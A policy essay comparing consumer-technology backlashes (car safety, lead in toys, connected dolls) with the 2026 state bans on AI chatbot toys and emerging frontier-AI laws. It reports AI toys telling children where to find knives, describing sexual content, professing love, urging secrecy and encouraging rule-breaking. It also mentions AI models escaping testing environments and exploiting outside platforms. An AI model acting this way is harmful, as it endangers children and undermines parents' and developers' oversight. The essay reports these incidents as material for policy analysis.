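The backlash against unsafe cars in the 1960s produced an American law that is still in force after 60 years. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, argued that car companies neglected safety in their designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologized at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966. Traffic crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. In September, President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which had passed both chambers without a vote against it. Congress created an agency to write standards for all cars, and the agency issued the first twenty within months, partly by borrowing from engineering practice and the government's own rules for buying cars. Carmakers had resisted regulation at first, but a federal law also protected them from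 conflicting state standards. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst show in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that after defeats in court, the agency wrote fewer ambitious standards and relied more on recalls.

### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after they became law, focusing on those that promised broad public benefits at the expense of organized interests. Such reforms are vulnerable because the public soon stops watching, while the groups that lost money still have lobbyists and a reason to fight the reforms.

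Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it. Lawmakers can close the institutions that the old interests used to get their way. The reform can also split a coalition that used to defend the old arrangement, or lead companies and other groups to invest in the new one, so that they would lose money if it ended.

Airline deregulation shows how this works. In 1978 Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes, and it later abolished the agency that had controlled them. New airlines entered the market and established ones spent heavily on networks built around hub airports, so there was soon no united industry to demand the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was less durable. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress remained free to grant new ones and did so over the following years. Many older Americans resented the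 tax that paid for a 1988 expansion of Medicare, and Congress repealed most of the expansion the next year.

The 2008 toy law fits Patashnik's account fairly well, although he did not write about it. The law gave testing laboratories steady business. Large toy makers and retailers built the tests into their contracts with factories, so repeal would save them little and would help cheaper competitors who did not test. Small manufacturers had the strongest reason to keep fighting the law, but the 2011 amendments softened it and met many of their complaints, which may have helped to preserve it.

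Hardly anyone has invested comparably in California's television law. It survives because few people have a reason to attack it, and such a law can last a long time with little effect. Voluntary safeguards are even weaker. For example, when Amazon ended local processing on its Echo speakers in 2025, no other company or laboratory stood to lose business.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares seven backlashes that led to binding standards with three that did not. It omits the 2026 bans on AI toys because they are recent and temporary. The time to adoption starts with the Norwegian tests of December 2016 for device security in California and connected toys in the EU, and with the CloudPets breach for Britain. In each case it ends when officials adopted the law, which could be years before the law applied.

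| Backlash | Physical injury | Cheap, objective test | Agency with jurisdiction | Technical standard ready | Industry wanted one rule | Time from outcry to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety, US | Yes | For some parts | No, Congress created one | Partly | Not at first | 9 months |
| Lead in toys, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 months |
| Children's websites, US (COPPA) | No | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | About 2.5 years |
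| Listening televisions, California | No | For the notice | State prosecutors | No | No, but no known opposition | 8 months |
| Device security, California | Rarely | For passwords | State prosecutors | No | No | 21 months |
| Device security, UK | Rarely | For passwords | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Almost 6 years |
| Connected toys, EU | Rarely | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Almost 5 years |
| Connected toys, US | Rarely | Yes, for Cayla's flaw | Split between two | No | No | No law |
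| Smart speakers, California | No | No | State prosecutors | No | No | No law |
| Television ads to children, US | Tooth decay | No | Yes | No | No | No rule |

Five of the seven laws passed without much physical injury, so injury is not necessary for a lasting rule. It is not sufficient either, since the FTC's plan to restrict television advertising failed even though it rested partly on harm to children's teeth. But the two laws that responded to deaths passed quickly, and agencies still visibly enforce them. Among the other five, only COPPA has a comparable record.

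An easy test for a hazard cannot explain why a law passes. Anyone with a phone could show that the Cayla doll was insecure, but Congress did nothing. Testing seems to matter more once a law has passed. A laboratory can determine whether paint contains too much lead, while British officials struggled to find out whether companies had even published a date for security updates.

An agency's existing jurisdiction matters most when the legislature is reluctant to act. Congress was willing to regulate cars in 1966 and created an agency to do it. The European Commission could act on the Norwegian findings without a new statute. The FTC also had authority over insecure toys, but only a slow procedure for turning that authority into a general rule. An agency needs a practical way to write rules for all companies, because the right to sue one company does not produce a standard.

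Rules can take effect sooner when a technical standard already exists. Congress could make the existing toy standard compulsory within months, while the EU had to delay its security rules for a year because the standards did not exist. California wrote its rule without a standard by using the word "reasonable", which left manufacturers and prosecutors to work out what it meant.

Industry support was strongest for the 2008 Act, which probably helps explain its speed and near-unanimous votes. The California laws suggest that weaker opposition can also be enough for a bill to pass. The state's television and device security bills both began with stronger requirements, such as consent or a signal that a device was recording, and became law only after these were removed. The 2022 smart speaker bill kept its consent requirement and passed both chambers unanimously, but the governor vetoed it. This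 is one of the better comparisons available because the same legislature considered all three bills within eight years, but it is imperfect because a different governor was in office by 2022.

Two conditions best distinguish the backlashes that produced lasting rules from those that did not. Someone with the practical power to make a general rule had a specific proposal, and it was one that companies could accept or that lawmakers were determined to impose. Injuries and industry support seem to speed up legislation and make enforcement more reliable. Fading attention does not distinguish the two groups well, because Britain and the EU adopted their rules long after the publicity over CloudPets had passed.

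Ten cases cannot establish much more than this. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never appear in the table, and several factors tend to occur together. The cases are also not fully independent, since the same doll influenced lawmakers in California and Brussels, and Mirai influenced those in California and Britain. Successes are easier to find than failures because laws are published, while a forgotten outcry may leave only a few news stories. A fair test would start with a list of every consumer backlash over some period, compiled before anyone checked which ones led to laws, but no such list appears to exist for household technology.

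## Why did the outcry over AI toys lead to sales bans in 2026?

In 2026 two states banned a whole class of talking toys, which no American legislature had done in response to Hello Barbie, Cayla or CloudPets. California's governor signed a four-year ban on September 10, and New York's signed a five-year ban on November 24. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund had published its findings about the Kumma bear in November 2025, so both laws came within about a year, slightly faster than Congress acted on lead paint.

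The Hello Barbie doll's replies came from thousands of prewritten lines, so Mattel could read everything it might say before selling it. An AI toy uses a large language model, which generates a new reply each time and will respond to almost any question, so nobody can check all its answers in advance. The model was also trained on huge amounts of internet text, much of it unsuitable for a three-year-old. Parents still have reason to worry about recordings, but they now also have to consider what the toy tells a child and whether the child grows attached to it.

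### What the testers heard

PIRG tested four AI toys in 2025. *Toys* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's bill, reports that three used some version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult subjects. Kumma, a toy bear, had the least consistent safeguards. It told the researchers where to find knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and when one of them raised a sexual topic, it introduced others.

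A year later PIRG tested seven toys and found similar faults in two other brands. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny both gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a quick check in a shop could miss the problem.

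Cluley's *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested five toys and found that most would help a child find dangerous items. One, the BubblePal Panda, acted out a detailed mass shooting when a tester asked it to. All five also undermined children's relationships with people by saying they loved the user, promising to keep secrets or encouraging the child to break parents' rules.

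In November 2026 NBC News tested a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, whose maker advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. When asked about historical atrocities, the cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that other toys in the test switched from English to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple".

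Adults asked the questions in these tests, including some that few small children would ask. The tests show that a toy can give such answers, but not how often a child would hear one in normal play. The samples were also small, and the testers may have chosen toys they expected to fail.

One exchange is harder to dismiss because the questions sound like a child's. A tester told Miko, a robot that sells for less than $150, that they liked jumping from high things, including a bunk bed, and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. The exchange appears in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a statement from the sponsor of New York's ban.

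Evidence on attachment is much weaker. The Cambridge researchers saw an AI toy fail to respond to a sad three-year-old, but they observed only 14 children, too few to show any effect on development. Supporters of California's bill mostly cited a commentary about adolescents and studies of voice assistants from 2017 and 2019, before toys of this kind existed. They had good reason to be cautious, but they could not show that these toys had harmed young children's social development.

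### A familiar kind of leak

The older problem of weak security persisted. In early 2026 the toy maker Bondu turned out to have left a web console open to anyone with a Gmail account. The console gave access to about 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations with their toys, along with names, birth dates and family details, according to Cluley.

CloudPets exposed far more recordings in 2017, but Bondu's transcripts may have been more revealing. Children chose to send CloudPets messages to relatives, whereas an AI toy asks questions and keeps the conversation going, so its log can contain whatever a child tells a friend. According to the sponsor's statement, two US senators also identified a public website in February 2026 where visitors could download thousands of pieces of data about Miko's interactions with particular children.

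COPPA already required companies to keep children's data secure, so these exposures showed that companies had failed to comply with the rule or regulators had failed to enforce it. The exposures supported the case against AI toy makers but did less to explain why legislators needed a new law.

### What the two laws prohibit

State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's bill, SB 867, in January 2026. It originally covered toys for anyone under 18, and still did when the Senate passed it in late May, according to the Canadian Toy Association. The Assembly amended the bill twice in August. By the final vote it applied to toys for children under 16, according to his office's press release, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, although one paragraph of the release still gives the limit as under 18.

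The final votes were nearly unanimous. LegiScan's *Toys* (2026) records a 74–1 vote in the Assembly on August 31, with four members absent. The Senate agreed to the amendments the same day without opposition, by 39 votes according to the bill's history and 40 according to the roll call. Nine Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the bill.

New York's shorter law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bans making, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing or selling a "chatbot toy" in the state. It covers products for children aged 12 or under, using the definition of a children's toy from the phthalate restrictions in the 2008 federal toy safety law. It takes effect on the 90th day after the governor's signature, or February 22, 2027, and expires five years later.

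| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the children the toy is for | Under 16 | 12 and under |
| Ban begins | January 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |
| Ban ends | January 1, 2031 | February 2032 |
| Who can sue | Anyone a violation injures | The state attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

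California's ban uses the enforcement system of SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots that Padilla also wrote. According to the June committee analysis, this system lets injured people sue. That avoids one weakness of the state's television law, which depends on public prosecutors who seem never to have used it. But plaintiffs must show they were injured, which may be hard for a parent whose child merely owns a prohibited toy.

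In New York, the attorney general does not have to prove that the toy hurt anyone. Penalties for a single violation could match VTech's entire COPPA settlement after 44 days. However, the enforcement clause mentions only an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. The New York State Senate's first version of the bill, from March 2026, would have let the attorney general sue anyone who broke the law. Hughes reports that the ban applies to online and physical retailers, but a shop could still argue that it only sells the toy and does not provide the chatbot inside it.

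The scope of both bans depends on what counts as a companion. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes smart speakers that do not form such a relationship. A company might therefore argue that the ban does not cover a toy that keeps no memory of past conversations. Such a toy would be less likely to encourage attachment, but it could still tell a child where to find knives.

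### Bills elsewhere

Legislators also proposed bills on AI toys in Pennsylvania, Maryland and Congress. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that Maryland's bill, which would have regulated the toys, died. In March 2026 senators wrote to the FTC about AI toys, much as their predecessors had written letters about dolls a decade earlier. Congress has passed no law on these toys, so the rules depend on the state where a family lives.

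Some states instead regulated chatbots in general. The Toy Association reported in March that Washington's legislature had passed a bill requiring regular reminders that the user was talking to an AI. The bill also restricted manipulative ways of holding a user's attention, such as fostering emotional attachment. A rule like that could apply to AI toys without singling them out.

### What the shops did

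Neither ban covers the 2026 holiday season, but retailers began removing the toys anyway. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to take the plush cat off their websites after NBC contacted them about it. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, did not respond and kept selling it for the time being. PIRG published its second round of tests on November 17, and within days Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled products it had flagged, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*.

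On November 23 more than 150 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. Fairplay, one of the organizers, had fought Hello Barbie and Aristotle under its former name, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood. On December 2 Fairplay announced that Amazon was well on the way to removing most of the toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) names eight affected brands, including Miko, Curio, Alilo and Contixo. AI companions for adults stayed on the site, and eBay had not followed Amazon's example, as Tangermann reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026).

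Retailers acted much faster than in 2017, when Amazon, Walmart and Target took more than a year to drop CloudPets. They may have learned from that episode. They also had less to lose this time, because they would soon have to stop selling many of these toys in two large states. Amazon said it would not sell them in California once the ban began, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

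Amazon told PIRG that brands must get approval before selling AI toys on its site and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of Fairplay said that "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks" and that it was unclear how the approval process would work. She wanted Amazon to make the process public and involve child development experts. Amazon did not promise to keep AI toys off its site permanently, and it can change this policy at any time, as it did when it removed a privacy setting from Echo speakers in 2025.

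Even after the withdrawals, campaigners urged more states to pass bans, arguing that families "cannot rely on corporations" to decide which toys are safe (Common Dreams, *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, 2026). In 2017, by contrast, American campaigners mainly wanted Cayla withdrawn from sale.

### The case against a ban

The Toy Association, which represents toy makers, opposes moratoriums and would rather the state study the toys. It is also writing its own safety guidelines for them, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

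In California the objections were mostly about drafting and liability. The Civil Justice Association of California, a group that campaigns against what it considers excessive litigation, said the definition of a toy was so broad it might include products nobody thinks of as toys. It expected the uncertainty to produce lawsuits without necessarily protecting consumers. The California Retailers Association wanted a shop to be liable only if it knowingly sold a prohibited toy. That is reasonable for a small shop, which may not know what software a stuffed animal uses, but less persuasive for a large online retailer, which can require its suppliers to disclose the software.

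Defining a toy was harder while the bill covered products for 17-year-olds, because products for teenagers are harder to classify as toys or gadgets. Lowering the age to 16 reduced the problem but did not remove it. New York largely avoided it by using a federal definition that toy makers have worked with since 2008.

A more basic objection is that a ban also removes toys that might be harmless or useful. Hinduja, who opposes prohibition, cites Kumma's quick repair. But the rest of the market evidently did not make the same repair, because a year later PIRG got the same sort of advice about knives and matches from another company's panda. NBC reached similar conclusions in 2025 and 2026. Public testing can get toys fixed one at a time, but parents still depend on somebody testing the toy they own.

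Those results support a rule for every maker, though not necessarily a complete ban. A state could require independent testing before sale, as federal law does for lead, but nobody has agreed on what the test should be. Padilla presented the ban as a "pause button" that would give the state time to work this out.

### Why did legislators act this time?

The most alarming tests came too late to influence the votes. New York's Senate passed its bill on June 2 and California's legislature finished voting on August 31, but NBC's test of the cat and PIRG's second report appeared in November. The legislators relied mainly on PIRG's 2025 findings about Kumma. The November tests may have encouraged Governor Hochul to sign, since her office cited a consumer group's tests, and they clearly influenced the retailers.

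Unlike the backlash over Hello Barbie, the outcry over AI toys was also connected to the deaths of children who had used chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in 2025 after long discussions of suicide with ChatGPT. Padilla began his argument for the toy ban with Setzer's death, and the committee's analysis describes both cases at length. City & State (2026) reports that New York lawmakers passed their toy ban together with a chatbot bill whose sponsor also referred to teenage suicides.

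Neither boy had been using a toy. Their deaths gave legislators a reason to distrust chatbots, and legislators extended that distrust to toys that use the same technology and are meant for much younger children. The inference is reasonable, but it has the odd result that a California teenager can now get the kind of app that worried legislators more easily than an AI toy. SB 243 requires such apps to follow a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind known minors to take breaks, but it does not ban them.

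SB 243 also made the toy ban easy to write. California had already defined a companion chatbot and decided who could sue, so Padilla only had to define a toy and ban toys that included such a chatbot. New York similarly took its definition of an AI companion from an existing state law. In the earlier cases, too, a rule was more likely when lawmakers had a usable law or proposal to build on.

Making the bans temporary made them even easier to support. A permanent safety standard would have to specify which answers are acceptable for a four-year-old, how to test a model whose replies change every time, and what to do after a software update. The moratoriums avoid these questions, so legislators who disagreed about the right standard could still agree that companies should not sell the toys until there was one.

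The bill faced unusually weak opposition. Only two organizations formally objected at the California committee hearing in June, and one of them said it would drop its opposition if the bill changed. By contrast, four large business groups had fought the state's 2019 smart speaker bill. Many AI toys come from small or little-known companies, and the exclusion for ordinary smart speakers gave Amazon and Google less reason to get involved. At least one major toy maker, Mattel, had an interest in the outcome because it had announced a partnership with OpenAI, but it had much less at stake than Amazon had with millions of Echo speakers already in homes.

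Companies may also have been busy with bills that threatened them more. California was considering two others, SB 1119 and AB 2023, that would set requirements for companion chatbots in every kind of product. The Canadian Toy Association reported that the Toy Association was working with an industry coalition on those negotiations. For most technology companies, rules on all chatbots would matter far more than losing the market for AI toys.

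The long campaign over social media probably made the toy bans easier to pass. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the New York bill, called AI toys the latest chapter in a repetitive story about technology companies that put profit ahead of children. Many of the same groups worked on both issues, and state officials already had experience confronting technology companies. In 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached a settlement with 29 states. The settlement may have made legislators more confident, but neither sponsor's statement mentions it, so there is no direct evidence that it affected the toy votes.

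Public alarm cannot fully explain the bans, because legislators in Maryland and Congress knew about the same deaths and could read the same PIRG report, but did not pass their bills on toys. California and New York also had existing definitions of companion chatbots and sponsors who offered a simple prohibition. Both states have Democratic governors and legislatures that were already active on technology, which may matter as much as anything in the bills. Two successes and a few failures are not enough to separate these factors.

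### What happens when the bans expire?

Neither ban can become a durable rule in its present form, because California's expires after four years and New York's after five. It is unclear whether a toy company or trade group will challenge either law in court before it expires.

A moratorium's usefulness depends on the work done during it, and New York cut a planned study from its bill. The first version ordered four state officials to report within four years on emotional dependency, the toys' educational value, how many parents used the controls, and how AI toys responded when a child seemed to be in danger. The Senate's amended bill dropped the study, and the versions in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) show that the Assembly's did too. Gounardes's June statement still described a task force that would study the risks, but the law does not create one.

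Padilla and the supporters of California's bill said that the pause would let policymakers and experts develop standards, but the bill, as the committee described it in June, did not assign that work to anyone either. If no standards are developed, the toys will become legal again without a vote when the pause ends, so companies that want to sell them can simply wait. Gounardes said that lawmakers could extend New York's ban or replace it with regulation. Either step would need enough votes to pass, possibly years after talking toys have dropped out of the news.

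The bans could also give the industry a reason to accept a permanent rule. A company that cannot sell its toys in two large states may prefer a demanding standard to another moratorium, just as toy makers came to support federal testing in 2007. The Toy Association's guidelines might then be a starting point. Congress made a voluntary toy standard compulsory in 2008, and a state could do the same with a good set of guidelines for AI toys.

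That would require a reliable way to test the toys' conversation, including over long sessions. The European Union will also need such a test in August 2030, when its toy regulation starts to require assessments of risks to children's mental health. California's ban ends five months later, so its legislators will have little time to learn from the European results before deciding whether to renew it.

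## What does this record imply for laws on advanced AI?

The toy bans restrict one use of a language model, but legislators have also begun to regulate the companies that build the models. These laws mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford to train. Legislators worry about much larger harms than a doll could cause, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

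### What binds developers in December 2026

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It makes major AI companies publish their safety protocols (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). They must also report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers (StateScoop). The law leaves the content of a safety plan largely to the company, so a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied.

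New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require AI developers to write safety plans and report threatening incidents to regulators within 72 hours. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the state will also create an office to oversee developers, who will pay a fee to register. The fee could help the law last, because a regulator with its own income is less likely to be short of staff than the CPSC was.

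Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028.

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements", but neither law seems to require developers to hire an auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

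SB 813 may also have lost provisions on its way through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly committee, the July version provided for a safety commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". McNerney's summary of the signed law mentions neither. The state's television and device security bills lost their more demanding provisions in the same way.

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Its rules for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, follow a separate timetable, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

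The main federal measure is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Like other voluntary codes, the Accord does not count as durable, however long it lasts.

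| Measure | Main duty on frontier developers | Start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | January 2031 |
| New York RAISE Act | Write safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | January 2032 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo yearly independent audits | 2028 for audits | 2033 |
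| California SB 813 | None, since assessment is voluntary | January 2027 | January 2032 |
| California AB 1405 | None, since it binds auditors | January 2029 for the registry | January 2034 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | August 2025 | August 2030 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promises only | September 2026 | Not a binding standard |

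It is too early to judge any of the statutes, although a change of governing party could test some of them sooner.

California may add to its laws. In September, after several incidents involving rogue AI systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the resulting recommendations, which include mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what happens to the recommendations.

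### Can Washington override the states?

The state laws could lose their force even if no state repeals them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order setting up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump asked officials to draft a national AI law for Congress, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. That exception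 covers only the draft, so it does not formally stop the task force from suing over a toy ban.

Legal pressure can change a law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mostly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

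In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, a later commission could withdraw it.

A statute would be much more secure. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23, they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

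Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a company's size. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it. A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with $10 billion in AI spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to continuously retain an independent verification organization. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend, for 90 days at a time, a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

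In exchange, federal preemption would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws that impose such obligations. Preemption would probably also rule out the mandatory audits that Newsom's advisers want, though its effect on a state shutdown power is less clear. Laws protecting minors would survive, so Congress seems less likely to override the toy bans than the frontier laws.

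The FRONTIER Act is very different from the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without setting up a federal regime for frontier developers. Under the Act, California's law might fail the durability test while the duty to publish a safety plan continued in federal law, much as the EU is replacing its radio equipment rules with a broader act.

In November, Trahan called for the federal law to set a minimum standard and let stronger state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reports. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which makes that version more likely. But Trump can veto it, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets has to start again. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee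 this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Has attention begun to fall?

Press interest in AI has already risen and faded once. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and used paid raters to judge the paragraphs about AI. Coverage fell from 1987, when disappointment with the technology set in, and reached its lowest level in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s, though the collection contained only 231 such mentions. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

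ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought a much larger wave. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI's share of Swiss news tripled and that members of parliament raised the subject far more often. The researchers also surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in the decisions they were asked about rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18 to 26 percent. This is evidence against the theory that people worry less about a product once they know it, although the second survey came only nine months after ChatGPT's release.

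Americans' concern about AI rose at about the same time and then stayed high. In Pew Research Center surveys, 37 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that public attention to AI risk surged. Attention does not seem to have fallen much since. California published its recommendations in November, Trahan revised her proposal the next day, and the White House was still setting deadlines for companies in December. But these are politicians' actions over only three months, and a monthly count of news stories or internet searches since September would be better evidence. Smith also notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign,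 so most candidates apparently did not expect it to decide many votes.

What people want may matter as much as how often they think about it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal favored either innovation or safety, gave control to either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, which made it possible to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

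Putting safety ahead of innovation had the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal (roughly 56 percent against 44). The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans were among those who favored safety most strongly, and they also preferred government control to self-regulation. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, which is encouraging for a law that has to survive a change in the governing party.

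Survey respondents could choose between proposals without giving up a useful product, though. The survey also took place only once, before the events of 2026, so it cannot show a trend. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did, and legislators probably hear from such people more often.

Few people turn such preferences into pressure on officials. In 2024 the US government asked for comments on whether developers should publicly release the inner workings of powerful models. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that it received 326, about three-quarters of them from individuals, and finds little sign that officials responded to them. The FTC's review of COPPA, a rule that parents could more easily connect to their own lives, drew hundreds of times as many comments.

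### Reasons to expect the laws to fade

Most people have not suffered any obvious harm from a frontier model, and parents affected by the VTech breach were in a similar position. Lawmakers respond faster to costs that people can see. In the week when none of the eleven AI bills had reached the floor, the House passed a bill on how utilities charge data centers for power, the Associated Press reported.

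But a frontier model could do far more damage than any doll. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such an event would draw more attention than any leaked recording. Smaller incidents have already influenced officials. The Governor of California justified the November proposals by citing dozens of cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

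There is no agreed way to show that a frontier model is safe. A similar difficulty helped defeat the FTC's plan to restrict advertising to children. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could easily disagree about that. The problem is more manageable because there are few frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each one in detail, which the FTC cannot do with children's apps. A regulator could also easily check whether a company has published a plan, though a published plan is weak evidence that the model is safe.

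Companies tend to drop voluntary promises that get in the way of a new product, as Amazon did in 2025 when it ended local processing of voice commands. The Accord could fail in the same way if an outside auditor delayed a profitable model. But the White House has more power over AI companies than Echo owners had over Amazon, because it can offer them contracts or threaten to regulate them. A voluntary scheme can also lead to a law, as Britain's code for connected products did.

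State regulators, the FTC, the White House and Congress all claim some authority over AI. Authority over talking toys was also divided, but the toy regulators mostly avoided the problem, whereas these bodies are competing to control AI regulation. The FRONTIER Act would let one new official in the Commerce Department write rules by the ordinary procedure, rather than the slow one that has held back the FTC, with 180-day deadlines for the main rules.

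National security gives the federal government another reason to act on AI, one it lacked with toys, apart from the NSA's alarm over Furby. It also gives opponents a new argument, that strict rules would help China overtake American companies.

AI products change faster than toys or speakers. Critics of California's first smart speaker bill warned that its central category would soon be out of date, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated even sooner. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, the Act will not cover those models. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary says officials can raise the threshold but mentions no power to lower it. The FTC has kept COPPA useful by amending it, but the latest amendments took almost seven years, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

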